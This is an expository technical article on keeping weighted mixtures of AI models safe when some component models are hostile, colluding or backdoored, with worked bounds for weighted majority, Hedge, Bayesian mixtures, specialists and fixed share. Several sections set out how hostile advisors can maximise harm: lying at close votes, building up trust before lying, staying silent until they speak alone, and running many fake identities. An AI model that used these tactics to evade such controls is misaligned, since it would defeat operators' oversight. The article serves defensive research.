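# Keeping mixtures of models safe when some components are adversarial

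## Combining advisors when some may be hostile

Prediction with expert advice is a branch of machine learning theory about making the same kind of decision repeatedly, using several sources of advice without knowing beforehand which ones to trust. The standard method is to give every source a weight, follow the weighted advice, and cut the weight of sources that turn out wrong. Researchers have studied such methods since about 1990, mostly to make good forecasts from forecasters of unknown quality. The methods also suit AI, because an operator can ask several models the same question, and one of them may have a deliberately planted hidden flaw or goals its developers never intended. The operator then needs to know whether cutting weights keeps the combination safe, and how much harm a bad model can do before its weight falls.

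Suppose a firm asks ten AI models every morning whether that day's shipment will clear customs by evening. In the evening, the firm learns the right answer. Each model is an *advisor*, which means any component whose advice a system combines with others', such as a model, a person or a hypothesis. (Theorists write "expert", without implying any expertise.) The *aggregator* is the rule that turns the ten answers into one. An advisor's *weight* is its current share of influence in the aggregator.

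The example resembles an early one from *How to Use Expert Advice*, in which Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1997) describe a forecaster who hears several predictions of rain each morning, announces a prediction, and is scored in the evening along with everyone else. They assume nothing about the weather, so it may follow a pattern, or an opponent may choose it to make the forecaster score badly.

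### Loss, weight and regret

The evening score is the *loss*, a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how bad a piece of advice or a decision was. In the simplest case, a right answer has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, so the total loss is the number of mistakes, as Slivkins (2019) notes in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*. If the aggregator may answer with a probability, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues define the loss as the distance between that probability and the truth, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If seven of the ten models say yes and all ten have equal weight, their average is 0.7. The loss is then 0.3 if the shipment clears and 0.7 if it does not. In each case, the loss equals the chance of being wrong for a firm that acted on a coin toss with a 70% chance of yes.

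Now suppose the shipment clears, and the firm halves the weight of every model that was wrong. All ten models started with the same *prior weight*, say 1, so the seven correct models stay at 1 and the three mistaken ones drop to ½, for a total of 8.5. Each correct model's share rises from 10% to 11.8%, and each mistaken model's share falls to 5.9%. A model that makes ten more mistakes than another ends up with about a thousandth of the other's weight. The *learning rate* determines how much one loss reduces a weight, and halving is a fairly large reduction. Weighted majority and Hedge, the two best-known rules, both work similarly.

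*Online Learning with Experts* (Sauerwald, 2022) traces a run of ten days with three advisors and halving. The advisors make three, four and six mistakes. The aggregator makes five, which looks poor, though Sauerwald warns that ten days are too few to conclude anything. On three of its five bad days, the aggregator followed the advisor that finished with the best record, because that advisor held more than half of the total weight. The weight an advisor gains through a good record also gives its bad advice more influence.

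*Regret* is the aggregator's total loss minus the total loss of the single advisor that did best in hindsight:

regret = (aggregator's total loss) − (smallest total loss of any advisor)

In Sauerwald's run, this difference is 5 − 3 = 2. Performance is measured relative to the best advisor because a worst-case guarantee on total mistakes would be uninformative. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues note that no prediction method can beat random guessing on the worst sequence of outcomes. A guarantee of doing nearly as well as the best advisor is informative, because on sequences where every method does badly, the advisors usually do badly too.

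The price is that regret carries no information about how good the best advisor is. Here are three possible panels of ten models, each consulted for 100 days:

| Panel | Best advisor's mistakes | Firm's mistakes | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains one excellent model | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Mediocre throughout | 30 | 37 | 7 |
| No better than chance | 50 | 57 | 7 |

The three firms did equally well when judged by regret, but the third would have expected fewer mistakes from tossing a coin. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1994) acknowledge this in *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice*, where they accept that their algorithm may lose heavily, but only if none of the experts is good.

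Even with that allowance, low regret is a strong property. If nine of the ten models are hostile and the tenth is excellent, a firm with low regret does almost as well as the tenth without ever knowing which one it is.

### What a hostile advisor may know and do

A *hostile advisor* chooses its advice to harm the combined system. The proofs in the conventional theory of expert advice already cover such advisors. Haussler and colleagues make no assumption about where the experts' predictions come from, and Ashkezari (2026), in *Robust Online Learning*, stresses that the standard guarantee holds for any set of experts, including experts that adapt as the game goes on. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, describe the conventional theory as one in which all experts honestly report what they believe,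 which fits its motivation better than its proofs. They ask a different question, which is how large a total loss a lying expert can force on the system when the weighting rule is fixed.

How much harm a hostile advisor can do depends on what it can see. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) distinguishes an *offline* adversary, which commits to its whole sequence of advice before the first day, from an *online* adversary, which sees every past weight, answer and outcome before choosing its next advice. The paper considers one honest and one hostile advisor with equal prior weights, combined by a standard weighting rule with a constant learning rate. In this setting, an online adversary can push the system's long-run average loss above the honest advisor's own error rate, but an offline adversary cannot.

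Both papers also assume that the hostile advisor knows the weighting rule and knows the true answer before anyone else does. The second assumption is generous to the advisor in customs clearance, but less so elsewhere. For example, a model that has planted a flaw in a program knows the right answer when somebody asks whether the program is safe. The hostile advisor also knows how accurate the honest one is. Etesami and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since anyone who watches the honest advisor for long enough can estimate its accuracy.

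Advisors may also collude. Sauerwald's lecture allows them to be "arbitrarily bad and correlated", and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues assume the worst case. In their game, a single adversary writes all the experts' advice, sees the forecaster commit to a prediction, and only then picks the outcome. No real group of colluding advisors has that much power, so a guarantee that holds in this game also holds against them.

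A smaller conspiracy can do damage that regret does not measure. Say three of the firm's ten models collude, know the right answer, and can foresee how the seven honest models will vote. On 90 days out of 100, at most one honest model errs. Three lies could not swing the vote on those days, so the colluders tell the truth. On the other ten days, the honest models split four to three in favour of the right answer, and the colluders lie, which turns a 7–3 majority for the right answer into a 6–4 majority for the wrong one. The colluders cause all ten of the firm's mistakes, yet each has only ten mistakes on its own record, while the honest models may well average fifteen. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the period, weighting by record makes things worse, because the liars have the best records. Regret is still zero, because the firm made no more mistakes than its best advisor.

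An adversary can also harm the firm by changing the events it faces. Regret compares the firm's losses with what another advisor would have lost on the same days, which assumes that the firm's choices don't affect what happens on those days. This assumption holds for an *oblivious* adversary, whose choices do not depend on what the aggregator does, but may not hold for an *adaptive* one. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an extreme example, which can be adapted to the firm. If the firm follows model 7 on day one, it loses a full unit every later day, whichever model it then follows. If it follows any other model on day one, it loses nothing on later days. A firm that starts with model 7 loses 99 units in 100 days but has zero regret, since every other choice on those days would have led to the same loss. The paper proposes *policy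 regret* instead, which compares the firm's losses with what it would have lost by following another advisor from the start, taking into account how the adversary would have responded. By that measure, the firm's regret is 99.

### Three things called a mixture

The firm's panel is a mixture in the oldest sense, since it combines separate advisors and weights them by their track records. It works only if the firm learns the right answer soon enough for it to be useful and can trust that answer.

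Models can also be combined on a single prompt. A language model assigns a probability to each possible output, and an operator with ten models can average the ten probability distributions. Sampling from the average is the same as picking a model at random and using its output. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that one unsafe model is enough to make the average unsafe. If nine models never write a security hole into a program and the tenth always does, the average produces one 10% of the time.

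Track records may not help against hostile models. Some unsafe outputs, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image, are provably impossible to detect by examining the output, so the models can't be scored on them. Kalai and colleagues assume that some number of the models are safe, without knowing which, and let the others be arbitrary or adversarial. Their method, consensus sampling, compares the probabilities that different models assign to the same output, and it may *abstain*, giving no output.

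In the third sense, the models read one another's answers. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) arranges language models in layers. Models in the first layer answer the question independently. Each model in the next layer receives the question and all of those answers, then writes a new answer. This repeats until a single model writes the final response. The method assigns no numerical weights to the answers. Its instructions warn that some may be biased or incorrect and leave the reading model to judge them, so an advisor's influence depends on how the next model responds to its text. The arrangement performs well when its members are honest. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a version of GPT-4, a group of openly available models scored 65.1%, against 57.5% for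 GPT-4o, then the strongest single model in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues took the name from "mixture of experts", a design in which a gating component inside one neural network distributes work among specialised parts. Those parts are not separate advisors in the sense used here.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

For advisors with track records, there are worst-case proofs that hold for every possible sequence of advice and outcomes, which no experiment could cover, but they bound only regret. Analyses of optimal attacks instead fix the aggregator's rule and compute the most damaging advice, which gives an actual amount of harm. However, that amount applies only to one rule in one simplified setting. The model shared by Etesami and Bayraktar and their colleagues has two advisors, and the honest one errs independently at a constant rate.

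Both approaches add up losses over many days, which makes sense only if the firm survives to the later days. Proofs about irreversible harm therefore concern rules that act when the plausible advisors agree and otherwise defer to someone trusted. These proofs typically assume *realizability*, meaning that at least one of the combined models is correct. Proofs about output distributions instead assume that enough of the models are safe. For these guarantees to be useful in practice, the safe models must also have *overlap*, meaning that they place enough probability on the same outputs. Without overlap, the risk bound for consensus sampling still holds, but the system mostly abstains.

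The evidence on layered groups of language models is experimental. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, observe that existing designs assume every member acts in good faith, and they tested what happens when that assumption fails. Instructing one of seven agents to deceive cut a group's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 49.2% to 37.9%. This shows that this particular group, whose models date from 2024, was vulnerable. A defence that succeeds in an experiment is weaker evidence that a group is safe, because another attacker might try something the researchers did not.

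Deployed systems face attackers with their own motives and plenty of time, which experiments lack. Etesami and colleagues mention film-rating sites, where some users misreport their opinions to influence the result. Records from such systems show which attacks people actually attempt, but they rarely include a comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much any one defence contributed.

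## What worst-case proofs guarantee for weighted advisors

Suppose the firm now consults 100 models about each shipment. 99 of them are hostile, and the other is honest and, we assume for now, never wrong. The firm knows that one of the models is never wrong, but not which one.

A rule called *halving* deals with this case. The firm follows the majority each day and permanently drops every model that turns out wrong. Whenever the firm errs, at least half of the remaining models erred with it, so the panel shrinks by at least half. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M of the original N models are left. The perfect model is always one of them, so N/2^M cannot fall below 1, which means that

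M ≤ log₂ N

For 100 models, log₂ N is about 6.6, so the firm makes at most six mistakes, however long the arrangement lasts and however cleverly the other 99 lie. The liars can force all six if the firm breaks ties in their favor. At least half of the remaining models lie each time and are dropped, which shrinks the panel from 100 to 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1.

The rule fails if the honest model makes one mistake, because the firm drops that model the same evening, leaving only adversarial ones. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) instead reduces an advisor's weight after a mistake, so a good advisor can remain in the mixture after one.

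### Following the total weight

Under weighted majority, the firm follows the side with more weight, then halves the weight of every model that was wrong. The proof tracks the total weight W, which starts at N if each of the N models has an initial weight of 1.

When the firm makes a mistake, it has followed the heavier side, so the models that were wrong held at least half of W. Halving their weights removes at least a quarter of W. W never rises on other days, so after M mistakes by the firm, W is at most N × (3/4)^M.

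Meanwhile, the best advisor has made m mistakes, so its own weight is (1/2)^m. The total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so

(1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M

Taking logarithms and solving for M gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41 (m + log₂ N)

If the honest model never errs, the firm makes at most 16 mistakes. This limit is ten higher than under halving because the weighted rule reduces a model's weight after a mistake instead of removing the model. If the honest model errs ten times, the firm makes at most 40 mistakes, while halving provides no guarantee.

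The limit grows only logarithmically with the number of hostile advisors, so another 100 liars would raise it by two or three mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that if k of the advisors are good, log₂ N becomes log₂(N/k). With ten perfect models among the 100, the limit drops from 16 to 8. The limit therefore depends on the share of the starting weight that good advisors hold.

The firm can also cut weights more gently, such as by 10% for each mistake. This lowers the multiplier on the honest model's mistakes from 2.41 to 2.05. But the liars then lose influence more slowly, so the limit on the firm's mistakes when the honest model is perfect rises from 16 to 89. The gentler cut improves the guarantee only when even the best advisor makes many mistakes.

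### Why a predictable vote can cost double

The multiplier never drops below 2, however small the cut. Weighted majority is deterministic, so anyone who knows the weights and the day's advice can predict the firm's decision. *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) restates the standard example, in which two advisors always disagree and an opponent who controls the outcomes makes the firm wrong every day for T days. Exactly one advisor errs each day, so the better of the two makes at most T/2 mistakes, half the firm's total. The argument applies to every deterministic rule.

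No one controls whether a shipment clears customs, but a hostile advisor that knows the answer in advance can get the same result from the honest advisor's ordinary mistakes. Say the honest model has a weight of 1 and a single hostile model has 0.9:

1. On a day when the honest model is wrong, the hostile one tells the truth. The firm follows the honest model and errs. The weights are now 0.5 and 0.9.
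2. On the next day that the honest model is right, the hostile one lies. It is now the heavier of the two, so the firm errs again. The weights are now 0.5 and 0.45, the same ratio as at the start.

On all other days the hostile model agrees with the honest one. After ten such cycles, each model has made ten mistakes and the firm has made twenty.

Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is for the firm to pick one model at random, with a probability equal to its share of the weight, and follow its advice. An opponent that knows these probabilities but can't foresee the draw can't be certain of making the firm err. In the long run, the firm's expected rate of mistakes can then come as close as desired to the best advisor's. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) notes that only randomised rules can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the number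 of rounds. A firm that announces a probability instead of a yes or no needs no random draw, because its loss already equals the chance of being wrong.

Randomising helps even when one advisor is perfect. *Online Learning with an Almost Perfect Expert* (Brânzei and Peres, 2018) compares several rules for this case. With 100 models, a firm that follows a randomly chosen model among those with clean records expects at most 4.2 mistakes, against six for the majority rule. Following the majority with a probability that depends on the majority's size lowers this to 3.3. No rule can guarantee less, so 99 hostile models can cause the firm to make about three mistakes even when the remaining model is perfect.

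### Hedge

*A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) extended the method to losses of any size between 0 and 1. It describes a gambler who divides each race's stake among several friends according to how well each has done so far. The paper's rule, Hedge, multiplies an advisor's weight by e^(−r × loss) after every round, where r is the learning rate. A loss of 1 halves the weight when r is about 0.69.

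The proof again compares the total weight with the weight of the best advisor. If the best advisor's total loss is L\*, its weight is e^(−rL\*), so the total is at least that much. In the other direction, a standard inequality due to Hoeffding shows that each round lowers the logarithm of the total weight by at least r times the aggregator's loss, less a correction of r²/8. Adding up T rounds and combining the two facts gives

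regret ≤ (ln N)/r + rT/8

The first term is the cost of learning too slowly which advisor is best, and it shrinks as r rises. The second is the cost of reacting too strongly to single losses, and it grows with r. The two balance at r = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound becomes

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

For 100 advisors, this gives:

| Days | Best learning rate | Weight left after one full loss | Most regret | Most regret per day |
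|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 55% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 83% | 48 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 94% | 152 | 0.015 |

Introductory treatments often prove a limit twice as large, as *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) does before pointing to the tighter analysis. The textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* shows that the smaller limit cannot be improved in general, even when no advisor is hostile. If every advisor answers by tossing a fair coin, and the outcomes are coin tosses too, any aggregator expects to be wrong half the time, but the luckiest advisor will do better. For large N and T, that advisor makes about √(T ln N / 2) fewer mistakes than T/2. Hostile advisors therefore cannot force much more regret on a well-tuned Hedge, when N and T are large, than coin-tossing advisors would force on any rule.

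Choosing the best rate requires knowing T in advance. If the firm doesn't know T, it can lower the rate gradually as the days pass, which roughly doubles the bound.

There is also a bound for a fixed learning rate, and it does not involve T at all:

total loss ≤ (r × L\* + ln N) / (1 − e^(−r))

With 100 models and a rate that halves weights, the right-hand side is about 1.39 L\* + 9.2. If the honest model never errs, the firm's expected mistakes are at most 9.2, compared with a limit of 16 for the deterministic vote. If it errs ten times, the limits are 23 and 40. When the best advisor is very good, this bound is far more useful than the square-root bound because it doesn't grow with the number of years the firm operates.

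### Weight as a gambler's wealth

The cleanest guarantee in the field applies to advisors that give probabilities and incur *logarithmic loss*, which is −ln of the probability they gave to what happened. A model that gives a shipment a 90% chance of clearing has a loss of 0.11 if it clears and 2.3 if it doesn't. A model that gives 0% to something that happens has an infinite loss.

The aggregator announces the weighted average of the advisors' probabilities. Once the outcome is known, it multiplies each advisor's weight by the probability that advisor gave the outcome, then divides by the probability the average gave it. This is Bayes' rule, with each advisor's initial weight as the prior probability that the advisor is right, so the scheme is a *Bayesian mixture*. It is also Hedge with a learning rate of 1.

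Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that the same arithmetic describes a betting market. Their traders follow the Kelly criterion, each staking the fraction of its wealth that maximises expected long-run growth. The market price then equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, and money moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule moves weight. A trader that agrees with the price keeps the same share of the money. Suppose instead that a trader with 10% of the money believes a shipment is 90% likely to clear, while the price implies 60%. If the shipment clears, the trader's share rises to 10% × 0.9/0.6 = 15%. If it doesn't, the share falls to 10% × 0.1/0.4 = 2.5%.

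The proof takes two lines. If the mixture's total loss is L and advisor i's is Lᵢ, multiplying all the daily ratios together turns a prior weight wᵢ into wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). All the weights sum to 1, so no single weight can exceed 1, and therefore

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

With 100 equally weighted advisors, the regret never exceeds ln 100, or about 4.6, however many rounds are played. The user doesn't have to tune a learning rate or guess the number of rounds in advance. Beygelzimer and colleagues stress that the result holds even if an adversary chooses all the predictions and outcomes.

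A small change to the argument gives a limit on the harm one hostile advisor can do. If the hostile advisor has prior weight w, all the other advisors can be treated as a single trader with starting wealth 1 − w. Provided the others would have given the same advice without it, the hostile advisor can raise the mixture's total loss by at most ln(1/(1 − w)). If w is 1%, the limit is about 0.01, however long the mixture runs. The mixture therefore gives the actual sequence of events at least 99% of the probability it would have given without the hostile advisor.

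*Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) uses traders' budgets as weights in a system with honest and adversarial advisors. A budget that can never go below zero limits the total net harm a single identity can do. But the model explicitly allows an attacker to build a reputation by submitting useful data, then use it to tell more damaging lies. A hostile advisor that has improved the forecasts by five units of loss can later worsen them by five units and still stay within the limit. The limit also applies to each identity separately, so one party can multiply it by secretly running many advisors under fake identities.

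### Where honesty would enter the proofs

The guarantees cover hostile advisors because the proofs don't depend on advisors' motives. The weighted-majority proof relies on the firm following the side with more weight, the rule for cutting weights, and the total weight being at least as large as any one advisor's weight. These hold whether a wrong answer came from ignorance, bad luck or a plan. Even the best advisor, which the proof uses as the benchmark for the firm, may be a hostile one that has mostly told the truth so far.

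The proof also doesn't require events to be independent of the aggregator. Arora, Hazan and Kale point out in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* that events may even depend on the current weights.

The proofs do assume that the firm scores every advisor correctly after each round and, in the randomised versions, keeps its draw secret. For Hedge, each loss must also have a known maximum. If the maximum daily loss is C instead of 1, the textbook's bound on regret becomes √(2 L\* C ln N) + C ln N. The last term is unavoidable, up to a constant factor, because an opponent can make any aggregator lose about C log N even when the best advisor loses nothing. If a firm has 100 models and could lose $1 million on one bad shipment, C ln N is about $4.6 million. If daily losses have no upper limit, the bound gives no guarantee.

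### How long a bad advisor keeps its weight

Under Hedge, the balance between a hostile advisor and an honest one depends only on their prior weights and total losses:

hostile weight / honest weight = (ratio of prior weights) × e^(−r × (hostile loss − honest loss))

The formula does not include time, so a hostile model that gives the same advice as the honest one for a thousand days has the same relative weight on day 1,001 as on day 1. Each time the hostile model is right and the honest model is wrong, the hostile model's relative weight rises, and under halving it doubles. It falls only when the hostile model incurs more loss than the honest one.

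So the answer to how long a bad advisor keeps its weight is that it can keep it indefinitely, as long as it behaves well. The proofs limit how much damage it can do when it stops. The simplest case is one where the honest advisors never err. Freund and Schapire's theorem covers any set of good advisors and any prior weights. If the hostile advisors start with a combined share s, the firm's expected mistakes over all time are at most ln(1/(1 − s)) divided by the fraction of weight that each mistake removes:

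| Hostile share at the start | Most expected mistakes, weights cut by 50% | Most expected mistakes, weights cut by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 23 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 46 |

A small hostile minority among perfect advisors is close to harmless. Even a majority does limited damage if the firm cuts weights sharply.

How close hostile advisors come to the proven limit on mistakes depends on how well they coordinate. The earlier example of a deterministic vote had 99 hostile models, one perfect model and a 50% cut. If all 99 give the wrong answer every day, their combined weight falls from 99 to 49.5, then to 24.8, and so on. It drops below the perfect model's weight of 1 after seven wrong answers, so the firm makes seven mistakes. The hostile models can cause 14 mistakes if they take turns, with just over half of the total weight behind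 the wrong answer on any one day and the rest keeping their weight for later. The proven limit is 16, so it is only slightly too pessimistic.

Real honest advisors make mistakes, and a hostile advisor gains relative weight each time it avoids one. In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 0.9, the hostile model used each gain immediately and caused two mistakes by the firm for every one by the honest model. It could instead build up its advantage first. Suppose the honest model errs five times while the hostile one is right. The firm makes the first of these mistakes with the honest model, but the hostile model then has more weight and keeps the firm right on the other four. By the end it has almost 29 times the honest model's weight, and it can make the firm err on any five later days.

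The saver causes six mistakes in total and the spender causes ten. Regret counts every mistake equally, so by that measure saving does less damage. But saving does more damage if some days matter much more than others, because the saver chooses when the mistakes happen.

### What a large prior weight on one trusted model buys

So far most of the examples have given all 100 models the same prior weight. An operator often has grounds for trusting one of them more, for instance because it is an older model whose behaviour the operator knows well. Littlestone and Warmuth note that with unequal prior weights, log₂ N in the bound becomes log₂(1/p), where p is the advisor's share of the total prior weight. This gives the following limits for a panel of 100 under the deterministic vote, with a 50% cut and the other 99 models splitting the remaining weight equally:

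| Trusted model's prior share | Firm's most mistakes if the trusted model never errs | If the trusted model errs ten times | If one of the other 99 never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 40 | 16 |
| 50% | 2 | 26 | 18 |
| 90% | 0 | 24 | 23 |
| 99% | 0 | 24 | 31 |

A prior share of 50% removes 14 mistakes from the first two columns and adds only two to the last. The increase is small because a good advisor's weight grows exponentially relative to that of bad ones, so a good advisor can make up a large initial deficit after a few rounds in which the others are wrong. Freund and Schapire accordingly advise giving the most initial weight to the options that seem most likely to do well.

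Prior weight does much less to limit the harm from the trusted model's own mistakes. A firm that always obeyed a model that errs ten times would make ten mistakes, yet the limit for the panel stays at 24 even when that model starts with 99% of the weight. This is because the trusted model's lead is finite. With a 90% share, it begins with nine times the weight of all the others combined. If the others are right on four days when it is wrong, they overtake it. The hostile models then hold most of the weight, and the trusted model regains it only as their lies are exposed.

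A lower learning rate slows this down. Suppose a firm gives one model 90% of the weight and tunes Hedge for 1,000 days with that model as the benchmark. Replacing ln N with ln(1/p) in the bound gives a rate of 0.03, and the firm's expected mistakes exceed the trusted model's by at most 7.3. But at such a low rate, the firm hardly learns from the other models. If an untrusted model turns out to be the best on the panel, the same formula allows the firm up to 241 more mistakes than that model. The firm has to decide how many extra mistakes it will accept if its trust is misplaced.

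An operator that can rank its advisors may also give the one in position i a prior weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). These weights add up to 1 over an infinite list. Littlestone and Warmuth analysed this scheme, and *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses the same weights to combine infinitely many advisors. If the best advisor makes no mistakes, the operator makes at most 2 when that advisor is first on the list, 16 when it is tenth and 32 when it is hundredth. Adding hostile advisors to the end of the list does not weaken the guarantee for those above them.

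The alternative is to keep the level of trust fixed. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule that follows an outside adviser with a set probability and otherwise uses a conventional algorithm. The paper applies the rule to caching, where an algorithm chooses which items to keep in a small, fast memory and a miss is a request for an item that isn't there. With room for 100 items and a 50% chance of following the adviser, the rule has at most 4 times as many misses as the optimum if the advice is always perfect, and about 21 times as many if it is always hostile. The conventional algorithm alone guarantees about 10 times. Because the adviser's influence is fixed, a hostile adviser gains nothing by behaving well at first, but the firm would still follow it for half its decisions after it had proved hostile.

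## Advisors that speak selectively, return or multiply

The guarantees so far assume that every advisor answers every day under one name. A hostile advisor can instead stay silent until a day that matters, regain its influence after the firm has caught it, or register under many names. Extensions of the weighting rules cover each of these cases, though researchers developed most of them for purposes other than defending against attacks, such as handling advisors that know only one subject.

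### How specialists work

Suppose some of the firm's models handle only food shipments and others only machinery. A *specialist* is an advisor that may give no advice on some days, and the firm scores it only on the days when it does. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (Freund, Schapire and colleagues, 1997) showed how to adapt a large family of weighting rules to such advisors. One of its examples is a program that sorts news articles by topic. The program has one specialist for each word in the vocabulary, which gives advice only when that word appears in the article.

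For logarithmic loss, their rule is the Bayesian mixture restricted to the models that give a forecast. The firm takes the weighted average of those forecasts. Once it knows the outcome, it applies the usual update to the weights of those models and leaves the weights of the other models unchanged.

Say model A has 50% of the weight and abstains, B has 30% and gives the shipment a 90% chance of clearing, and C has 20% and gives it 40%. The firm's forecast is (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) / 0.5 = 70%. If the shipment clears, B's weight rises to 0.3 × 0.9/0.7 = 38.6% and C's falls to 0.2 × 0.4/0.7 = 11.4%. Together they still hold 50%. Weight moves only between models that made forecasts, so A's weight cannot change on a day when it abstains.

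The proof for the ordinary mixture carries over, so for a specialist i with prior weight wᵢ,

(firm's loss on days when i speaks) ≤ (i's loss on those days) + ln(1/wᵢ)

Thus, if a food specialist has 1% of the prior weight, the firm's total loss on the days the specialist speaks is at most 4.6 more than the specialist's own loss on those days. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses who speaks each day, what they advise and what happens next, so it already covers advisors that strategically stay silent.

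### Silence as a strategy

A hostile specialist can stay silent for years and still have exactly its prior weight on the critical day, whatever the other advisors have done in the meantime. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* by Mourtada and Maillard (2017) contains a slightly worse result for the firm. The general form of the rule treats a silent advisor as if it had repeated the firm's own forecast, so under squared error and similar losses, the advisor's share of the weight can rise while it waits but never fall.

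When the specialist finally makes a prediction, its influence depends on which other models make one too. Suppose 100 models each have 1% of the weight. The hostile one gives the true outcome a probability of 0.1%, and every honest model that makes a prediction gives it 90%.

| Honest models speaking | Hostile model's influence | Firm's probability for the truth | Firm's loss | Hostile model's weight afterwards |
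|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.001% |
| 9 | 10% | 81% | 0.21 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 0.80 | 0.002% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 1% |

The last row is the troubling one because a specialist that speaks alone determines the forecast completely, however small its weight. It keeps that weight even after a disastrous error, because no other speaker is there to receive it, and it can do the same again the next time it speaks alone. Colluding specialists that give identical advice also lose no weight if no one else speaks.

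None of this violates the bound. On those days the firm loses exactly as much as the hostile specialist, which is within that specialist's limit, and the honest specialists' limits cover only the days when they speak. The firm is therefore unprotected on days when no good advisor speaks. These may well be the days that matter most, since most specialists have no opinion about unusual shipments.

The firm is less protected on days when only a few good advisors speak than on days when they all do. Freund and colleagues also compare the firm with a fixed mixture of specialists, weighting each day by the share of the mixture that speaks. Suppose that 50 of the 100 models are honest and give the truth a probability of 100%, while the other 50 give it 0%. If all of them speak on the first day, the firm loses ln 2, or 0.69, and every hostile model's weight drops to zero. If instead each honest model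 covers a different type of shipment, and one hostile model covers each type too, the firm loses 0.69 the first time each type comes up. By dividing up the types, the hostile models cause a total loss of 34.7, fifty times as much, with the same starting weight. This total equals the theorem's bound when one-fiftieth of the good mixture speaks each day.

One remedy is to include a default advisor that always gives a forecast, even if that forecast is always 50%. If the default starts with half the weight, the firm's total loss over all days can exceed the default's by at most 0.69. A hostile model that shares the other half with 98 honest ones starts with 0.5% of the weight, so it has 1% of the influence when only it and the default give forecasts.

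That protection weakens as the honest models gain weight. The default loses weight to them each day that they give the true outcome 90% and it gives 50%. After nine such days, the default holds about 0.5% of the weight, the same as the hostile model that has stayed silent throughout. If only those two then speak, the hostile model has half the influence. The bound on total loss still holds because the honest models have put the firm well ahead of the default, but the hostile model can now cause losses that use up that lead. A firm that wants protection every day has to keep the default's influence fixed, or decline to act when the models that speak hold little of the total weight.

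### Who decides when an advisor speaks

The operator can also decide when advisors speak, instead of leaving that choice to them. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) does this for weather forecasts, in a setting without hostile advisors. Some of its advisors are deliberately biased towards cold or heat and are useful only during cold spells or heat waves that the ordinary forecasts miss. A separate machine-learning model predicts when they will help and activates them then. A hostile advisor in such a system could not choose when to speak, but it might try to influence the model that activates it.

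A second approach scores every model separately on every type of case. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, describe the method, which goes back to earlier work by Tosh and Hsu. The operator creates one specialist for each pair of a model and a group, and that specialist speaks whenever a case belongs to the group. Groups may overlap. For losses between 0 and 1, the firm's regret on each group is then at most about

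√(n × ln(number of pairs))

where n is the number of times the group has come up, leaving out a constant factor and a very slowly growing term. With ten models and 20 types of shipment there are 200 pairs, and ln 200 is only 5.3. A model that is reliable on common shipments and lies about one rare type now has a bad record on that type, and its good record elsewhere does much less to hide it.

But the record has to be built up first. The formula gives regret of about 0.02 per shipment on a type that has come up 10,000 times, about 0.23 after 100 times, and more than 1 after four times, which is no guarantee. Sun and colleagues show that the average error can shrink much faster, in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, if the best model for a group beats every differing rival by a clear margin throughout the group, not just on average. Their faster rate also assumes that cases arrive independently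 from one fixed distribution, so it offers little against an opponent who chooses when the rare case arrives.

### Forgiveness and fixed share

Weights based only on the whole record are also slow to adapt when a different model becomes the better one. Suppose model A's forecasts beat model B's by 0.5 units of loss a day for 100 days, and then the customs office changes its procedures and B becomes better by the same amount. By then, A's weight is e^50 times B's. B needs another 100 days to catch up, and the firm follows the worse model for most of that time.

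Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, dealt with this by comparing the firm with the best sequence of advisors, where the sequence may switch a limited number of times. In a common version of their rule, known as *fixed share*, the firm updates the weights as usual, then takes a fraction α of every advisor's weight and divides what it has collected equally among all N of them:

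new weight = (1 − α) × (updated weight) + α/N

No weight can then fall below α/N. With ten models and α = 1%, the floor is 0.1%, so a model that becomes good after a long bad spell needs its weight to grow at most 1,000-fold to recover.

For logarithmic loss, the price over T days against a sequence with k switches is at most

ln N + k ln(N/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))

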